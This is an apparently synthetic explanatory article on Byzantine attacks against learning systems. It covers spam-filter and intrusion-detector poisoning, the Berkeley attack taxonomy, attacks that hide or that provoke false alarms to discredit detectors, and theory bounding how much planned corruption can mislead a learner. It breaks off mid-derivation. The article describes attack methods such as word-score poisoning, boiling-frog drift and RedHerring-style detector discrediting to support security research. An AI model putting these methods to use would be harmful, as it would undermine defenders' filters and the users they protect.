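# Byzantine attacks on learning systems: planned corruption, concealment and provoked false alarms

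## What a Byzantine attacker on a learning system is

A Byzantine attack on a learning system is an attempt to make the system fail by feeding it false data or false reports that the attacker has planned with the system in mind. The usual targets are detectors, which are programs that learn from examples to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. They include spam filters, virus scanners and the intrusion detection systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Systems that many participants train together face the same danger from dishonest participants. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals and traitors, which concerned the reliability of computers rather than learning, and it gained a second meaning when it was applied to learning systems.

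### The retraining loop

A spam filter learns from messages that someone has sorted into spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes, which security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used as their test case, counts how often each word appears in each group. It gives a word a high score if the word occurs mostly in spam and a low score if it occurs mostly in legitimate mail. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), the filter combines the scores of the words in a new message into one number and compares that number with two thresholds to label the message "spam", "unsure" or "ham" (legitimate mail). Because spam changes, a filter trained on last year's mail soon misses this year's spam, so the operators retrain it from time to time on old and new messages together. The new filter sorts the next weeks' mail, which then goes into the next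 round of training.

A detector can make two kinds of mistake, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, define in the standard way. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless input that the detector marks as harmful, such as a friend's invitation that lands in the spam folder. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that the detector lets through. ("Positive" means only that the test came out as "harmful", as in medicine.)

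A learned detector relies on stationarity, the assumption that the data it will meet come from the same distribution as the data it trained on. If this assumption fails, a low error rate on old mail does not guarantee a low error rate on new mail. Ordinary drift violates the assumption slightly, but an attacker can violate it severely, because anyone who can send email can write part of the next training set. Corrupting what a system learns by supplying some of its training data or training updates is called poisoning.

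Suppose the word "agenda" has appeared in 40 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in one of 5,000 spam messages, so it counts strongly in a message's favour. An attacker sends 60 blatant spam messages containing "agenda", and the recipient correctly marks them all as spam. After the next retraining, the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, so it starts to count against legitimate messages that contain it.

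An attacker can also train a spam filter to accept spam. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same words, so a filter that only checks which words occur learns from the first messages that this set of words is harmless and later lets the pitch through. The spammer has to make sure the filter is retrained between the two mailings. It would be harder to prepare the filter for a pitch with words as notorious as "Viagra".

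In both examples every label in the training set is correct. The attacker chose what the messages contained and honest people labelled them, so careful labelling does not by itself keep poisoned messages out. Barreno and colleagues write that users who see a filter fail may lose confidence in it and abandon it, while a failure that nobody sees can be even more dangerous. An attacker may want users to abandon the filter, or may want its failures to go unnoticed.

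### The generals and their traitors

Computers that must not fail often run the same calculation on several processors and take a majority vote on the result. The vote is useful only if all the working processors start from the same input, but a broken component can send different values to different processors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this difficulty as a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city. Their generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a common plan, but some of them may be traitors who want to prevent agreement.

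Lamport gave the problem a story to get it noticed. In a later note on the paper, he recalls thinking that a puzzle about dining philosophers had drawn more attention than it deserved, which he put down to its story. The generals were at first Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanian to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, and the generals became Byzantine.

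In the exact version one commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to the others, his lieutenants. A solution is a procedure for exchanging messages that meets two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that he sent.

The loyal generals follow the procedure, and the traitors may do anything. With unsigned messages, whose contents the sender fully controls, the problem can be solved only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

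Take a commander and two lieutenants, with one traitor among the three. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him: "the order I got was retreat." Two stories fit what Lieutenant 1 has heard. Perhaps the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, in which case the second condition obliges Lieutenant 1 to attack. Or perhaps the commander is the traitor and sent the two lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 has no means of telling these situations apart, so he must do the same in both, and that means attacking whenever the commander tells him to. Lieutenant 2 can reason in just the same way about an order to retreat. So when the commander really is the traitor, and sends "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, each loyal lieutenant obeys his own order and the first condition fails. (The three authors warn that informal arguments in this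 area often mislead, and send the reader to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper of theirs.)

The three-general result extends to larger armies. Suppose some procedure let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing the parts of *m* generals. A single traitor among the three would control at most *m* of the parts, so the procedure would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution. Hence coping with *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. The same bound holds even if the loyal lieutenants only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

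Adding one more general solves the problem. With a commander and three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true values and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants exchange them truthfully, so they all hold the same three values and make the same choice.

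Without signatures, traitors do their damage by lying about what somebody else said. Signatures that nobody can forge prevent this, and the problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order that the commander never signed, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" by comparing the orders they received.

### Two senses of one word

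In distributed computing, "Byzantine" covers any departure from the procedure, accidental or malicious. When Lamport and colleagues apply their generals problem to computers, they explain that "loyal" means nonfaulty, and one of their examples of treachery is a weak electrical signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. The traitor is a device for proofs and needs no motive. If a procedure works whatever the faulty parts do, its designer doesn't have to guess how they will fail.

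At one point in the paper, however, the difference between accident and malice does affect the design. How a processor should sign its messages depends on whether the threat is "Random Malfunction" or "Malicious Intelligence". Against random malfunction, the paper proposes a simple formula. The message is a number *M*, the processor has a secret odd number *K*, and the signature is the remainder when *M* × *K* is divided by *P*, a power of two. A malfunctioning processor will produce the right remainder about as rarely as a blind guess would.

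An intelligent opponent can do better than chance at forging a signature. Let *P* be 16 and *K* be 7. The message 3 gets the signature 5, because 21 divided by 16 leaves 5. An opponent who has seen that message and its signature can look for an odd number below 16 that, multiplied by 3 and divided by 16, leaves 5. Only 7 does, so the opponent now knows *K* and can sign any message. A larger *P* does not help, since a quick procedure finds *K* from any odd message and its signature. The formula therefore gives no protection against an intelligent opponent, although it works against random faults. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" treats the design of signatures that can withstand such an opponent as a problem in cryptography.

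In machine learning security, the word came to mean that intelligent enemy. Huang and colleagues write that sophisticated adversaries "exhibit Byzantine behaviors" when they craft input that leads the learner to a wrong decision rule once it retrains on that input. They add that such adversaries are patient and adapt their behaviour to their goals. The 1982 sense is broader, since it also covers faults with no goal behind them, such as a weak signal on a wire.

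Tygar drew the contrast most plainly in 2016, when he told Popular Science for its article *Fooling the machine* that learning algorithms are "defined to handle random noise" and "not crafted to handle Byzantine data". Random noise here means random corruption, which consists of errors that occur by chance and do not depend on how the system works. The opposite is planned corruption, which consists of false data or reports that somebody chose with the learning system in mind. The article blurs this distinction a few lines earlier by explaining Byzantine data as the general idea of unreliable information, which would include random noise.

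The older sense remains in use. *Communication with Adversarial Users*, a survey by Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026), applies "Byzantine" to networks in which one or more legitimate users may deviate arbitrarily from the rules, while the receiver knows neither who they are nor whether there are any. The survey distinguishes these models by the adversary's place inside the system; a jammer who disturbs the channel from outside falls under a different theory. Much of the mathematics still deals with Lieutenant 1's predicament, in which several explanations fit the same observation. The receiver can rely only on what is true under all of them.

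Confusing the senses causes mistakes in both directions. A proof that a system tolerates any behaviour by up to *m* participants covers the patient schemer, as long as its other assumptions hold. Two of those assumptions, that the generals know who sent each message and that the number of traitors is limited, may not hold for email, where a spammer can open as many accounts as the mail providers allow. The two-thirds figure does not carry over either, because it applies to deciders who must reach the same decision by exchanging messages, and a spam filter decides alone.

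Few conclusions carry over in the opposite direction. If a defence has withstood some clever attackers in experiments, the result covers only those attackers, and calling it "Byzantine robustness" implies a theorem that nobody has proved. An impossibility result establishes that some pattern of behaviour would defeat the system, but not that a real attacker could find that pattern or would know enough to carry it out. An engineer's report of a Byzantine fault in a working computer is not evidence of an attack.

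### The Berkeley taxonomy

In the security sense, "Byzantine" describes the kind of opponent but little of what the opponent does. The Berkeley group had already built a classification of attacks, first in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) and then in the papers of 2010 and 2011. It sorts attacks by three questions.

Attacks differ in whether the attacker influences training. In a causative attack, the attacker does so by controlling some of the training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the learned detector unchanged and sends it new inputs, perhaps observing its verdicts.

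Attacks can be classified by the kind of failure they cause. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs past the system undetected. An availability attack makes the system unusable or denies service to legitimate users, usually through false alarms. The 2011 paper adds privacy attacks, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

Attacks differ in how specific their aim is. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as causing any miss at all. The paper treats this as a spectrum.

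There are eight classes of attack if we leave out privacy. The 2010 paper illustrates them with four stories about a spam filter, each with a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

| | Integrity (mainly misses) | Availability (mainly false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | "The spam foretold": prepare the filter to accept one particular spam, or any of several variants | "The rogue filter": teach the filter to block one particular message, or normal email broadly |
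| **Exploratory** | "The shifty spammer": disguise one chosen spam, or any spam, so that the existing filter passes it | "The unwanted reply": flood one particular inbox, or any of several |

The message about watches belongs in the top left cell and the poisoned "agenda" in the top right.

The meaning of "availability" has shifted slightly. In 2006 it meant so many false alarms and missed attacks that the system became effectively unusable. By 2010 Barreno and colleagues tied it mainly to false alarms, and the 2011 paper gives the older definition in its list and the newer one in the explanation below. The difference matters when comparing experiments, because a detector that raises no false alarms but misses half of all attacks could count as unavailable under the older definition, but counts as a failure of integrity under the newer one.

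The three questions are based on a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses one method for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the inputs that the trained detector will classify. The procedure trains the detector on the corrupted data, and both players are judged by how it classifies the corrupted inputs. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not corrupt the training data.

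The group assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training data, because in security it is safer to overestimate an opponent. It is more careful about how much power to give the attacker, who may be unable to choose the labels. The key quantity is the fraction of the training data that the attacker controls, since a learner can hardly learn anything useful from data that come entirely from an enemy.

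The eight classes describe possible attacks, but attackers had not used them all equally. Huang and colleagues observed in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on working filters were mostly exploratory integrity attacks, which obscure the words that mark a message as spam or pad it with innocent ones. They found causative attacks "more compelling" to study. Much of the research on poisoning therefore began with attacks that researchers devised themselves.

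### Adapting, hiding and crying out

In discussing Byzantine behaviour, Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who is patient and adapts to achieve several goals, including keeping attacks undetected and getting harmless input classified as an attack. Three strategies follow: changing behaviour as the system responds, hiding the attack, and provoking false alarms until people stop believing the detector. Only the false-alarm attack is defined by the error it produces. Adaptation is a way of playing the game and concealment restricts the attacker's moves, so either can occur in any cell of the table.

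An adaptive attacker chooses each move after seeing the data, the defence or the system's responses, whereas an oblivious attacker must fix the corruption before seeing the data. An attacker who corrupts the training of a detector that is trained only once would have little to adapt to. Huang and colleagues note in a footnote that an adaptive method of corrupting the data is unnecessary in that case, unless the distribution of the data shifts and calls for retraining. Retraining gives the attacker a chance to act again. The 2006 paper had made the same point about systems that learn continuously, whose decision rules change over time by design, which gives an adversary the chance to shape the change.

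An attacker can also adapt by probing the system. A response such as "Request denied" reveals some information, and an attacker who knows which learning algorithm produced the detector may need only a few well-chosen probes to find its decision boundary. But Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a sudden cluster of inputs near that boundary could expose a careless attacker, so sending more probes to learn more also increases the risk of discovery.

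An attacker can be patient without being adaptive. In a boiling-frog attack, the attacker poisons the detector in small, growing steps, so that after each retraining it accepts a little more than before. When Huang and colleagues tried this on a network detector, their attacker increased the amount of poisoning by a fixed percentage every week, which did not require reacting to what the detector did.

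Concealment fits most naturally with integrity attacks. Someone who has trained a filter to admit a certain message needs the filter to stay in service, unsuspected, until the message arrives. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, a 2004 paper that classifies attackers by their goals, defines the "Stealth" adversary as one that aims to damage a system by altering its state and must therefore avoid detection until the damage is complete. Targeted attacks should be easier to hide. One defence that the Berkeley group proposed in 2006 is to test each newly trained detector on a set of known intrusions and become suspicious if it misses unusually many, but a detector that had been trained to miss only a single intrusion would probably pass this test.

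An attacker can hide its identity or hide the attack itself, and the survey by Cai and colleagues distinguishes the two. A communication system is "spoofable" if a dishonest user can leave the receiver unsure which user is dishonest. It is "overwritable" if the dishonest user can replace someone else's message with a counterfeit and make it appear that no attack took place. Every overwritable system is spoofable, but some systems are only spoofable, and their victims may know that something is wrong without knowing whom to exclude. The distinction applies particularly well to shared training, where a server that suspects an attack must still decide whose updates to discard.

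False-alarm attacks are availability attacks, and they also work on detectors that don't learn. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, showed how to provoke false positives in Snort, an intrusion detector that matches traffic against written rules, and called the technique "squealing". Learning detectors are also open to a causative version, in which the attacker trains the detector to raise false alarms on its own. Huang and colleagues describe one such attack, by Chung and Mok, on Autograph, a program that learned to block computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network, so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a service, and Autograph derives a rule that blocks the real requests. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack.

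Attackers provoke false alarms for different reasons. Sometimes blocking the input is the goal, as when an unscrupulous merchant wants a competitor's orders to go to a spam folder. More often the alarms are a step toward something else. Huang and colleagues reason that a user who finds many legitimate messages in the spam folder is likely to switch the filter off, and then sees the spammer's advertisements. The taxonomy classes this as an availability attack, although its purpose is to get harmful input through, because it classifies attacks by the first error they cause. A patient attacker may care only about how people respond to that error. The 2004 paper calls this attacker "Nuisance", an adversary who continually sets off alarms to discredit the system, perhaps so that its administrators will ignore or disable the alarms before a different attack begins.

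Alarms can do harm even when operators still trust them. *RADAMS* (2021), a study of industrial control systems, considers attackers who mix feints with real attacks. Repeated login attempts set off so many alerts that the overloaded staff fail to respond in time to a sensor that reports an abnormal temperature. An alert set off by a feint is a borderline case of a false alarm, because someone really is trying to log in, but with little chance of doing damage.

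A later attack on text classifiers depends on distrust alone. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website that runs two programs on each post: a classifier that looks for, say, hate speech, and a detector that checks whether somebody has doctored the text to fool the classifier. The attacker adds words that set off the detector and leave the classifier's verdict correct. A human moderator called in to check finds the classifier right and the alarm apparently pointless, and after enough such cases, so the reasoning goes, stops trusting the detector. This is an exploratory attack, since it leaves the training of both programs alone. (An older "red herring" attack, which Huang and colleagues also discuss, is a different thing: it plants spurious features in the training data of a virus detector so that later copies of the virus can drop them and slip through.)

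Rusert requires the doctored text to keep its meaning for human readers, because a moderator who noticed that the text was odd might conclude that the detector had been right. Most attempts to discredit a detector also depend on concealment. The attacker needs people to notice the false alarms without learning that an attack caused them, or they will blame the attacker and keep the detector.

*Cry Wolf* (Roden, 2020) takes the name of its web application from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The application is for studying how security analysts cope with a high rate of false alarms, which in that work come from the detection system and not from an attacker. It is unclear who first extended the fable to alarms that an attacker provokes. The fable fits those alarms imperfectly, because the boy raises the alarm and tells the lie himself, and the villagers are right to stop believing him.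 In a false-alarm attack, the attacker causes someone else's alarm to go off, and defenders who stop responding to it do what the attacker wanted.

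## Theory: why planned corruption does more harm than random corruption

Poisoning is worthwhile only if a small amount of well-chosen false data does more damage than the same amount of accidental error. Learning theory measures this difference for systems that learn to classify, and robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly wrong data, measures it for averages and similar summaries.

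### Random label errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes an imaginary customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During a training period, colleagues search every traveller, and the official compares each traveller's appearance with the result. The official then chooses a rule that should be wrong about no more than, say, 10% of future travellers.

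Some searches give the wrong answer, because the searchers miss a stash or find contraband that somebody else hid in an innocent traveller's suitcase. Angluin and Laird assume that every search has the same chance of going wrong, whatever the traveller looks like and however the other searches turn out. Under that assumption, the official can learn a good rule at any error rate below one half.

The method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results. If 40% of the results are wrong, the true rule disagrees with about 40% of them. A rule that is wrong about 10% of travellers disagrees with 40% of the results for the travellers it gets right and 60% for those it gets wrong, or 42% overall. In general, the gap between the true rule and an unacceptable one is at least *e*(1 − 2*r*), where *e* is the error the official will accept and *r* is the rate of wrong results. The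 gap disappears only at *r* = ½, when the results are no better than coin flips.

A small gap takes many examples to detect. With 100 candidate rules, a target error of 10% and a required confidence of 98%, Angluin and Laird's bounds require 86 examples if every result is right and about 46,000 if 40% are wrong. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing, although Angluin and Laird give a fast method for one important family of rules. Random errors therefore mean that learning needs more examples and can need more computing, but they don't limit the accuracy it can eventually reach.

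### Two truths behind the same data

Planned errors do impose such a limit. In the malicious-error model, a biased coin flip decides whether the learner receives a genuine example or one made up by an adversary. The adversary knows the true rule, the source of the examples and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that for almost any family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error below *e* once the adversary's share of the examples reaches *e*/(1 + *e*). For a target error of 10%, that share is about 9.1%.

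In their proof, the adversary makes two different possible worlds produce the same data. Suppose a spam filter has to learn whether prize notices and delivery notices are spam. In world A, prize notices are spam and delivery notices are legitimate. In world B, it is the other way round. In both worlds, spam is 10% notices and 90% crude advertisements, and legitimate mail is 10% notices and 90% personal letters. The filter receives 1,100 examples labelled "spam", 100 of which the adversary made up.

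| Examples labelled "spam" | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Crude advertisements | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| Prize notices | 100 honest | 100 made up |
| Delivery notices | 100 made up | 100 honest |

The filter has no way to identify the honest examples, so it cannot tell the two columns apart. The adversary corrupts the examples labelled "legitimate" in the same way, and they too contain 100 notices of each kind in both worlds. Like Lieutenant 1, the filter has to guess which world it is in, and if it guesses wrong it misclassifies 10% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail. An adversary with more than 9.1% of the examples can get the same result by sending honest ones part of the time.

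Random label errors at the same rate would not have this effect. Nine out of ten would fall on advertisements and letters, where correct labels far outnumber them, and a prize notice in world A would still carry the right label ten times as often as the wrong one. The adversary puts all of its false labels on notices, so half of the labels on notices are false even though only an eleventh of all the examples are.

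According to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, the limit holds however much data the learner has, and the number of examples needed grows steeply as the corruption rate approaches the limit. The limit is also lower when the operator wants higher accuracy. An adversary who controls just under 1% of the examples can defeat a filter that is supposed to err on at most 1% of messages, whereas the customs official could aim for 1% error even with 40% of the search results wrong, given enough travellers. Kearns and Li showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples still works if the corruption rate is below a quarter of the target error, though finding that rule may take very long.

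The theorem applies to learners that must work with any source of examples. The trick depends on notices making up a tenth of the mail, and would do less damage if they were rarer. It also requires the adversary to write the labels, which the spammer who poisoned the word "agenda" could not do.

### The mean and the median

Estimating an average is simpler than learning a rule, so the effect of planning is easier to calculate. Suppose a system takes 100 readings, of which 95 are honest and five are corrupt. The honest readings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Suppose first that the corruption is accidental, and each fault is equally likely to add 990 to the true value or subtract 990 from it. In five cases out of eight, the faults split three to two. Four of them then cancel, and the remaining one moves the mean by about 10.

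An attacker sends the value 1,000 five times. The readings now add up to 95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000 = 5,950, which moves the mean by about 50, to 59.5. The attacker can move it by about 50,000 by sending 1,000,000 instead.

The median, the middle value when the readings are put in order, hardly changes. With five false readings at the top, the middle of the hundred falls near the 50th of the 95 honest readings instead of the 48th. If the honest readings follow a bell curve, the median shifts by about 0.07 standard deviations, whether the false values are 1,000 or 1,000,000. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives the general shift as about 1.25 standard deviations times the corrupted share, apart from small corrections.

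An attacker who can overwrite readings can do more harm than one who can only add them. Replacing the five lowest of the hundred honest readings with high ones moves the median to about the 55th-lowest original reading, a shift of 0.13.

These shifts are no larger than chance error, since the median of 100 clean readings typically misses the true mean by about 0.13. But chance error shrinks as readings accumulate. With 10,000 readings it is about 0.013, while an attacker who adds 5% of them still moves the median by 0.07. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this lasting error the cost of contamination. No estimator can avoid an error roughly proportional to the corrupted share, for much the same reason that the spam filter had to guess. Two bell curves with slightly different means overlap almost completely, and the attacker can use the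 false readings to hide the difference.

Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, traces these methods to an old dispute about how to measure the spread of data. Statisticians did not develop them with attackers in mind. Fisher had shown that the root-mean-square deviation is 12% more efficient than the average absolute deviation when errors follow the bell curve exactly. Tukey later pointed out that the advantage reverses if 0.2% of the readings come from a curve three times as wide. Huber estimates that real data typically contain between 1% and 10% gross errors. Accidental errors can therefore also make a good method perform poorly, and it is not extreme to assume that 5% of readings are bad.

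### The breakdown point

Statisticians often summarise an estimate's resistance to corruption by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (2025) gives the breakdown point for *n* readings as 1/*n* for the mean and 1/2 for the median. With 100 readings, an attacker therefore needs to corrupt only one to move the mean arbitrarily far, but 50 to do the same to the median.

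Nelson (2010) applies the idea to security in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a Berkeley thesis, and suggests using such measures to compare learning procedures before deployment. He warns of a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. On clean, normally distributed data, for example, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to reach the same precision.

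A breakdown point only concerns unlimited damage, and an attacker may be content with less. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical measure very pessimistic and ask instead how many readings somebody has to change to move an estimate by a set amount. If readings can take any value, changing one is still enough to move the mean by any amount. For the median of 100 bell-shaped readings, about 19 changes are enough for a shift of half a standard deviation and about 34 for a whole one. Both numbers are well below the classical figure of fifty, which can therefore make the median look safer than it is. The smaller numbers would matter to an attacker who only needs to raise a detector's alarm threshold by a limited amount.

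### Many measurements at once

Learning systems usually handle many numbers together. Let each reading now consist of *d* separate measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let there be enough readings that chance errors average out. An attacker supplies 5% of the readings. Suppose the system takes the median of each measurement separately. The attacker can shift all *d* medians by 0.07 by making each false reading extreme in every measurement at once. These small errors combine, by Pythagoras' theorem, into a total error of 0.07 × √*d*, which is 0.7 for 100 measurements and 7 for 10,000.

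Other extensions of the median have the same weakness. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. Its error also grows with √*d*, according to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) finds the problem in most natural candidates.

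Discarding distant readings and averaging the rest does not solve the problem either. If each reading contains 10,000 measurements, their small deviations add up, and an honest reading lies about 100 from the true mean. The attacker can place false readings at the same distance, where they do not stand out. The honest deviations largely cancel in the average because they point in all directions, but the false readings all deviate in the same direction. Since they make up 5% of the data, they move the average by 5.

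Tukey proposed a version of the median whose error depends on the corrupted share and not on *d*, the number of measurements. It is the "deepest" point in the data, chosen so that the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many readings as possible on the smaller side. However, computing it is intractable beyond a few dimensions. Until 2016, according to Kamath, every known method either took time exponential in *d* or had an error that grew with *d*.

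"Robust Estimators in High Dimensions" presented a fast method whose error does not grow with dimension. False readings can shift the average substantially only if they agree on a direction, and this agreement increases the variance along that direction. In the example with 10,000 measurements, the variance along the attacker's line would be about 476, compared with 1 for honest data. If no direction has excess variance, the average must be close to the truth, and if one does, the defender can look there for readings to remove. The method requires knowing how much honest data vary, which is easier to assume in a theorem than to establish in practice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, treat combining participants' updates in shared training as the same problem of estimating a mean, and attacks on such training exploit the growth of error with dimension.

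### Whether it helps to see the data first

The attacker who overwrote the five lowest readings had to know which they were. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) study how much such knowledge helps an attacker. An oblivious attacker can only distort the source of the examples, while an adaptive attacker alters the sample itself. Both know the learner's method and have the same corruption budget, such as 5% of the examples.

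Inspecting the readings helped the attacker very little against the median. The shift doubled because low readings disappeared, and an oblivious attacker can also remove them by distorting the source so that the lowest 5% of its values come out high.

Inspecting the data helps an attacker more in a counting problem that Blanc and Valiant analyse. Suppose we want to estimate how many numbered tickets a drum contains by drawing one at a time, noting its number and putting it back. In 10,000 draws, we would see about 50 repeated numbers if there were a million tickets and about five if there were ten million, so we can estimate the total from the number of repeats. An adaptive attacker who may delete 0.5% of our records can delete the repeats, which makes the drum appear to contain far more tickets than it does. An oblivious attacker has to choose which tickets to suppress before the draw, without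 knowing which ones will come up twice.

The defence is to collect far more records than the method needs and run the method on a random selection of them. Among a million draws from a million tickets, more than a third repeat an earlier number. With a budget of 0.5%, the attacker can't delete nearly that many repeats, and doesn't know which records we will select.

Blanc and Valiant proved that this works in general. Take any method that succeeds against the oblivious attacker with *n* examples. Run on *n* examples picked at random from a larger collection, it does almost as well against the adaptive attacker. A large enough collection has a size of the order of

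*n*⁴ (ln *k*)² / *s*⁴,

where *k* is the number of different things an attacker can turn one example into and *s* is the loss in success probability that we will accept. If the attacker can only delete, *k* is 2, because each example either stays or goes. If the attacker can write anything, *k* is the number of possible examples, which must be finite. Measurements on a continuous scale therefore need rounding first.

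Taken literally, the formula implies that a method that needs 100 examples would need about half a trillion when *s* = 0.1 and only deletions are allowed, ignoring an unstated constant. "Equivalent" here allows any polynomial increase in the number of examples. The actual increase may be smaller, but it cannot always be small, since the ticket problem alone requires going from about *n* examples to about *n*². Based on the theorem, Blanc and Valiant recommend that practitioners try subsampling, and they conclude that keeping a data set secret adds little robustness.

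*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a learning problem with infinitely many possible examples in which the equivalence fails. A learner can solve it if an oblivious attacker adds false examples, but no amount of data is enough if the attacker is adaptive. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the extra data the theorem requires grows with *k* and becomes infinite here. Lechner, Bie and Kamath call the problem somewhat contrived, so it matters mainly as proof that the finiteness condition is necessary.

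Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, examined a different advantage, the freedom to choose which examples to corrupt. In the model behind the 9.1% limit, a coin flip determines which examples the attacker can corrupt. A "nasty" attacker sees the whole sample and picks them. If the learner has to cope with every possible source of examples, this freedom gives the attacker almost no advantage. If the source is fixed and known, it can help the attacker enormously. Assuming standard cryptography is sound, there are problems where a fast learner can withstand the coin-limited attacker at some corruption rate but not a nasty one at a thousandth of that rate, or at any smaller fraction of it.

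The gap arises because random corruption leaves traces that planned corruption can remove. An attacker who can't choose which examples to replace will often leave an honest example beside a false one that contradicts it, and a learner can use the contradiction to detect tampering. A nasty attacker, who can choose, removes the honest example. Blanc and colleagues found that, against learners that ignore contradictory pairs, the nasty attacker's advantage is equivalent to at most about a doubling of the corruption rate.

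### What the theorems assume about attackers

These results all concern a single round of corruption, and an attacker who can act again before each retraining faces a different problem. They also don't show whether anyone mounts such attacks. Kearns and Li took their adversary from earlier work by Leslie Valiant, and studied it partly to cover hardware faults and bad transmission lines, whose errors are too unpredictable to describe with a simple probability distribution. Like the traitorous general, this adversary is a hypothetical attacker used in proofs. It knows the true rule and exactly how often each kind of message occurs, which a real spammer would have to find out.

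The theorems also leave out the difficulty of an attack, because they take the corrupted share as given. To corrupt one eleventh of an email filter's training data, an attacker must add 100,000 messages to a million honest ones. Sending that many emails is easy, but getting the recipients to label them as the attack requires may be impossible. The same theorem applies to falsifying one eleventh of a hospital's blood-pressure readings, although that would be a different task. Nelson similarly cautions that the feasibility of his attacks on SpamBayes, the attacker's motive and the means of contamination may not carry over to other domains.

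Huber points out that the same 1% contamination has entirely different effects in samples of 10 and of 1,000. A sample of 10 will usually contain no bad readings, but if it contains one, a tenth of its data is bad.

To rely on a guarantee, a defender must know that the corrupted share of the data stays below the guarantee's limit. When label errors are random, the defender can estimate their rate from the examples, as Angluin and Laird showed. An attacker can thwart any such estimate by sending examples that look genuine. The defender then has to estimate the share from other evidence, such as how many of the people who can contribute data are strangers.

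## Theory: how far a patient attacker can shift a detector

When an attacker can act before every retraining, each round starts from a detector that the previous round has already shifted. Researchers have worked out how far such an attacker can shift one very simple detector.

### A ball around the average

An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags whatever looks different. The simplest kind turns each input, such as a request to a web server, into a point in space and calculates the average of the points it has learned from. It accepts a new input if its point lies within a fixed distance *R* of this centre. The detector then adds accepted inputs to its training data and recalculates the centre. It leaves out flagged inputs, so one extreme value can't shift the centre as it could shift an unfiltered mean.

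Nelson came to this model after he and his colleagues built a detector for email viruses without considering that somebody might contaminate its training data. He studied the ball because it was easier to analyse than that detector, but detectors like it were also in use. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, say that distance from an average is a popular method in intrusion detection because it needs little computing.

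Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion whose point lies outside the ball. The attacker first sends an input whose point lies on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to the intrusion. The detector accepts it, and the ball's centre and edge move slightly toward the intrusion. The attacker places the next point on the new edge and continues until the ball contains the intrusion. This moves the centre toward the intrusion as fast as possible, because each point lies in the direction of the intrusion and at distance *R* from the centre, the farthest the detector accepts. Let *D* be the required shift, measured in radii, so that an intrusion three radii beyond the original edge requires *D* = 3.

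### When the detector keeps all its data

Suppose the detector starts with *N* honest points, never discards any, and receives only attack points from then on. The first attack point is one of *N* + 1 and moves the centre by *R*/(*N* + 1). The second moves it by *R*/(*N* + 2), and so on. After *i* attack points the centre has moved by

*R* × [1/(*N* + 1) + 1/(*N* + 2) + … + 1/(*N* + *i*)],

which is close to *R* × ln(1 + *i*/*N*) and never exceeds it. Setting this equal to *D* × *R* and solving for *i* gives the attacker's cost:

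*i* ≈ *N*(*e*^*D* − 1).

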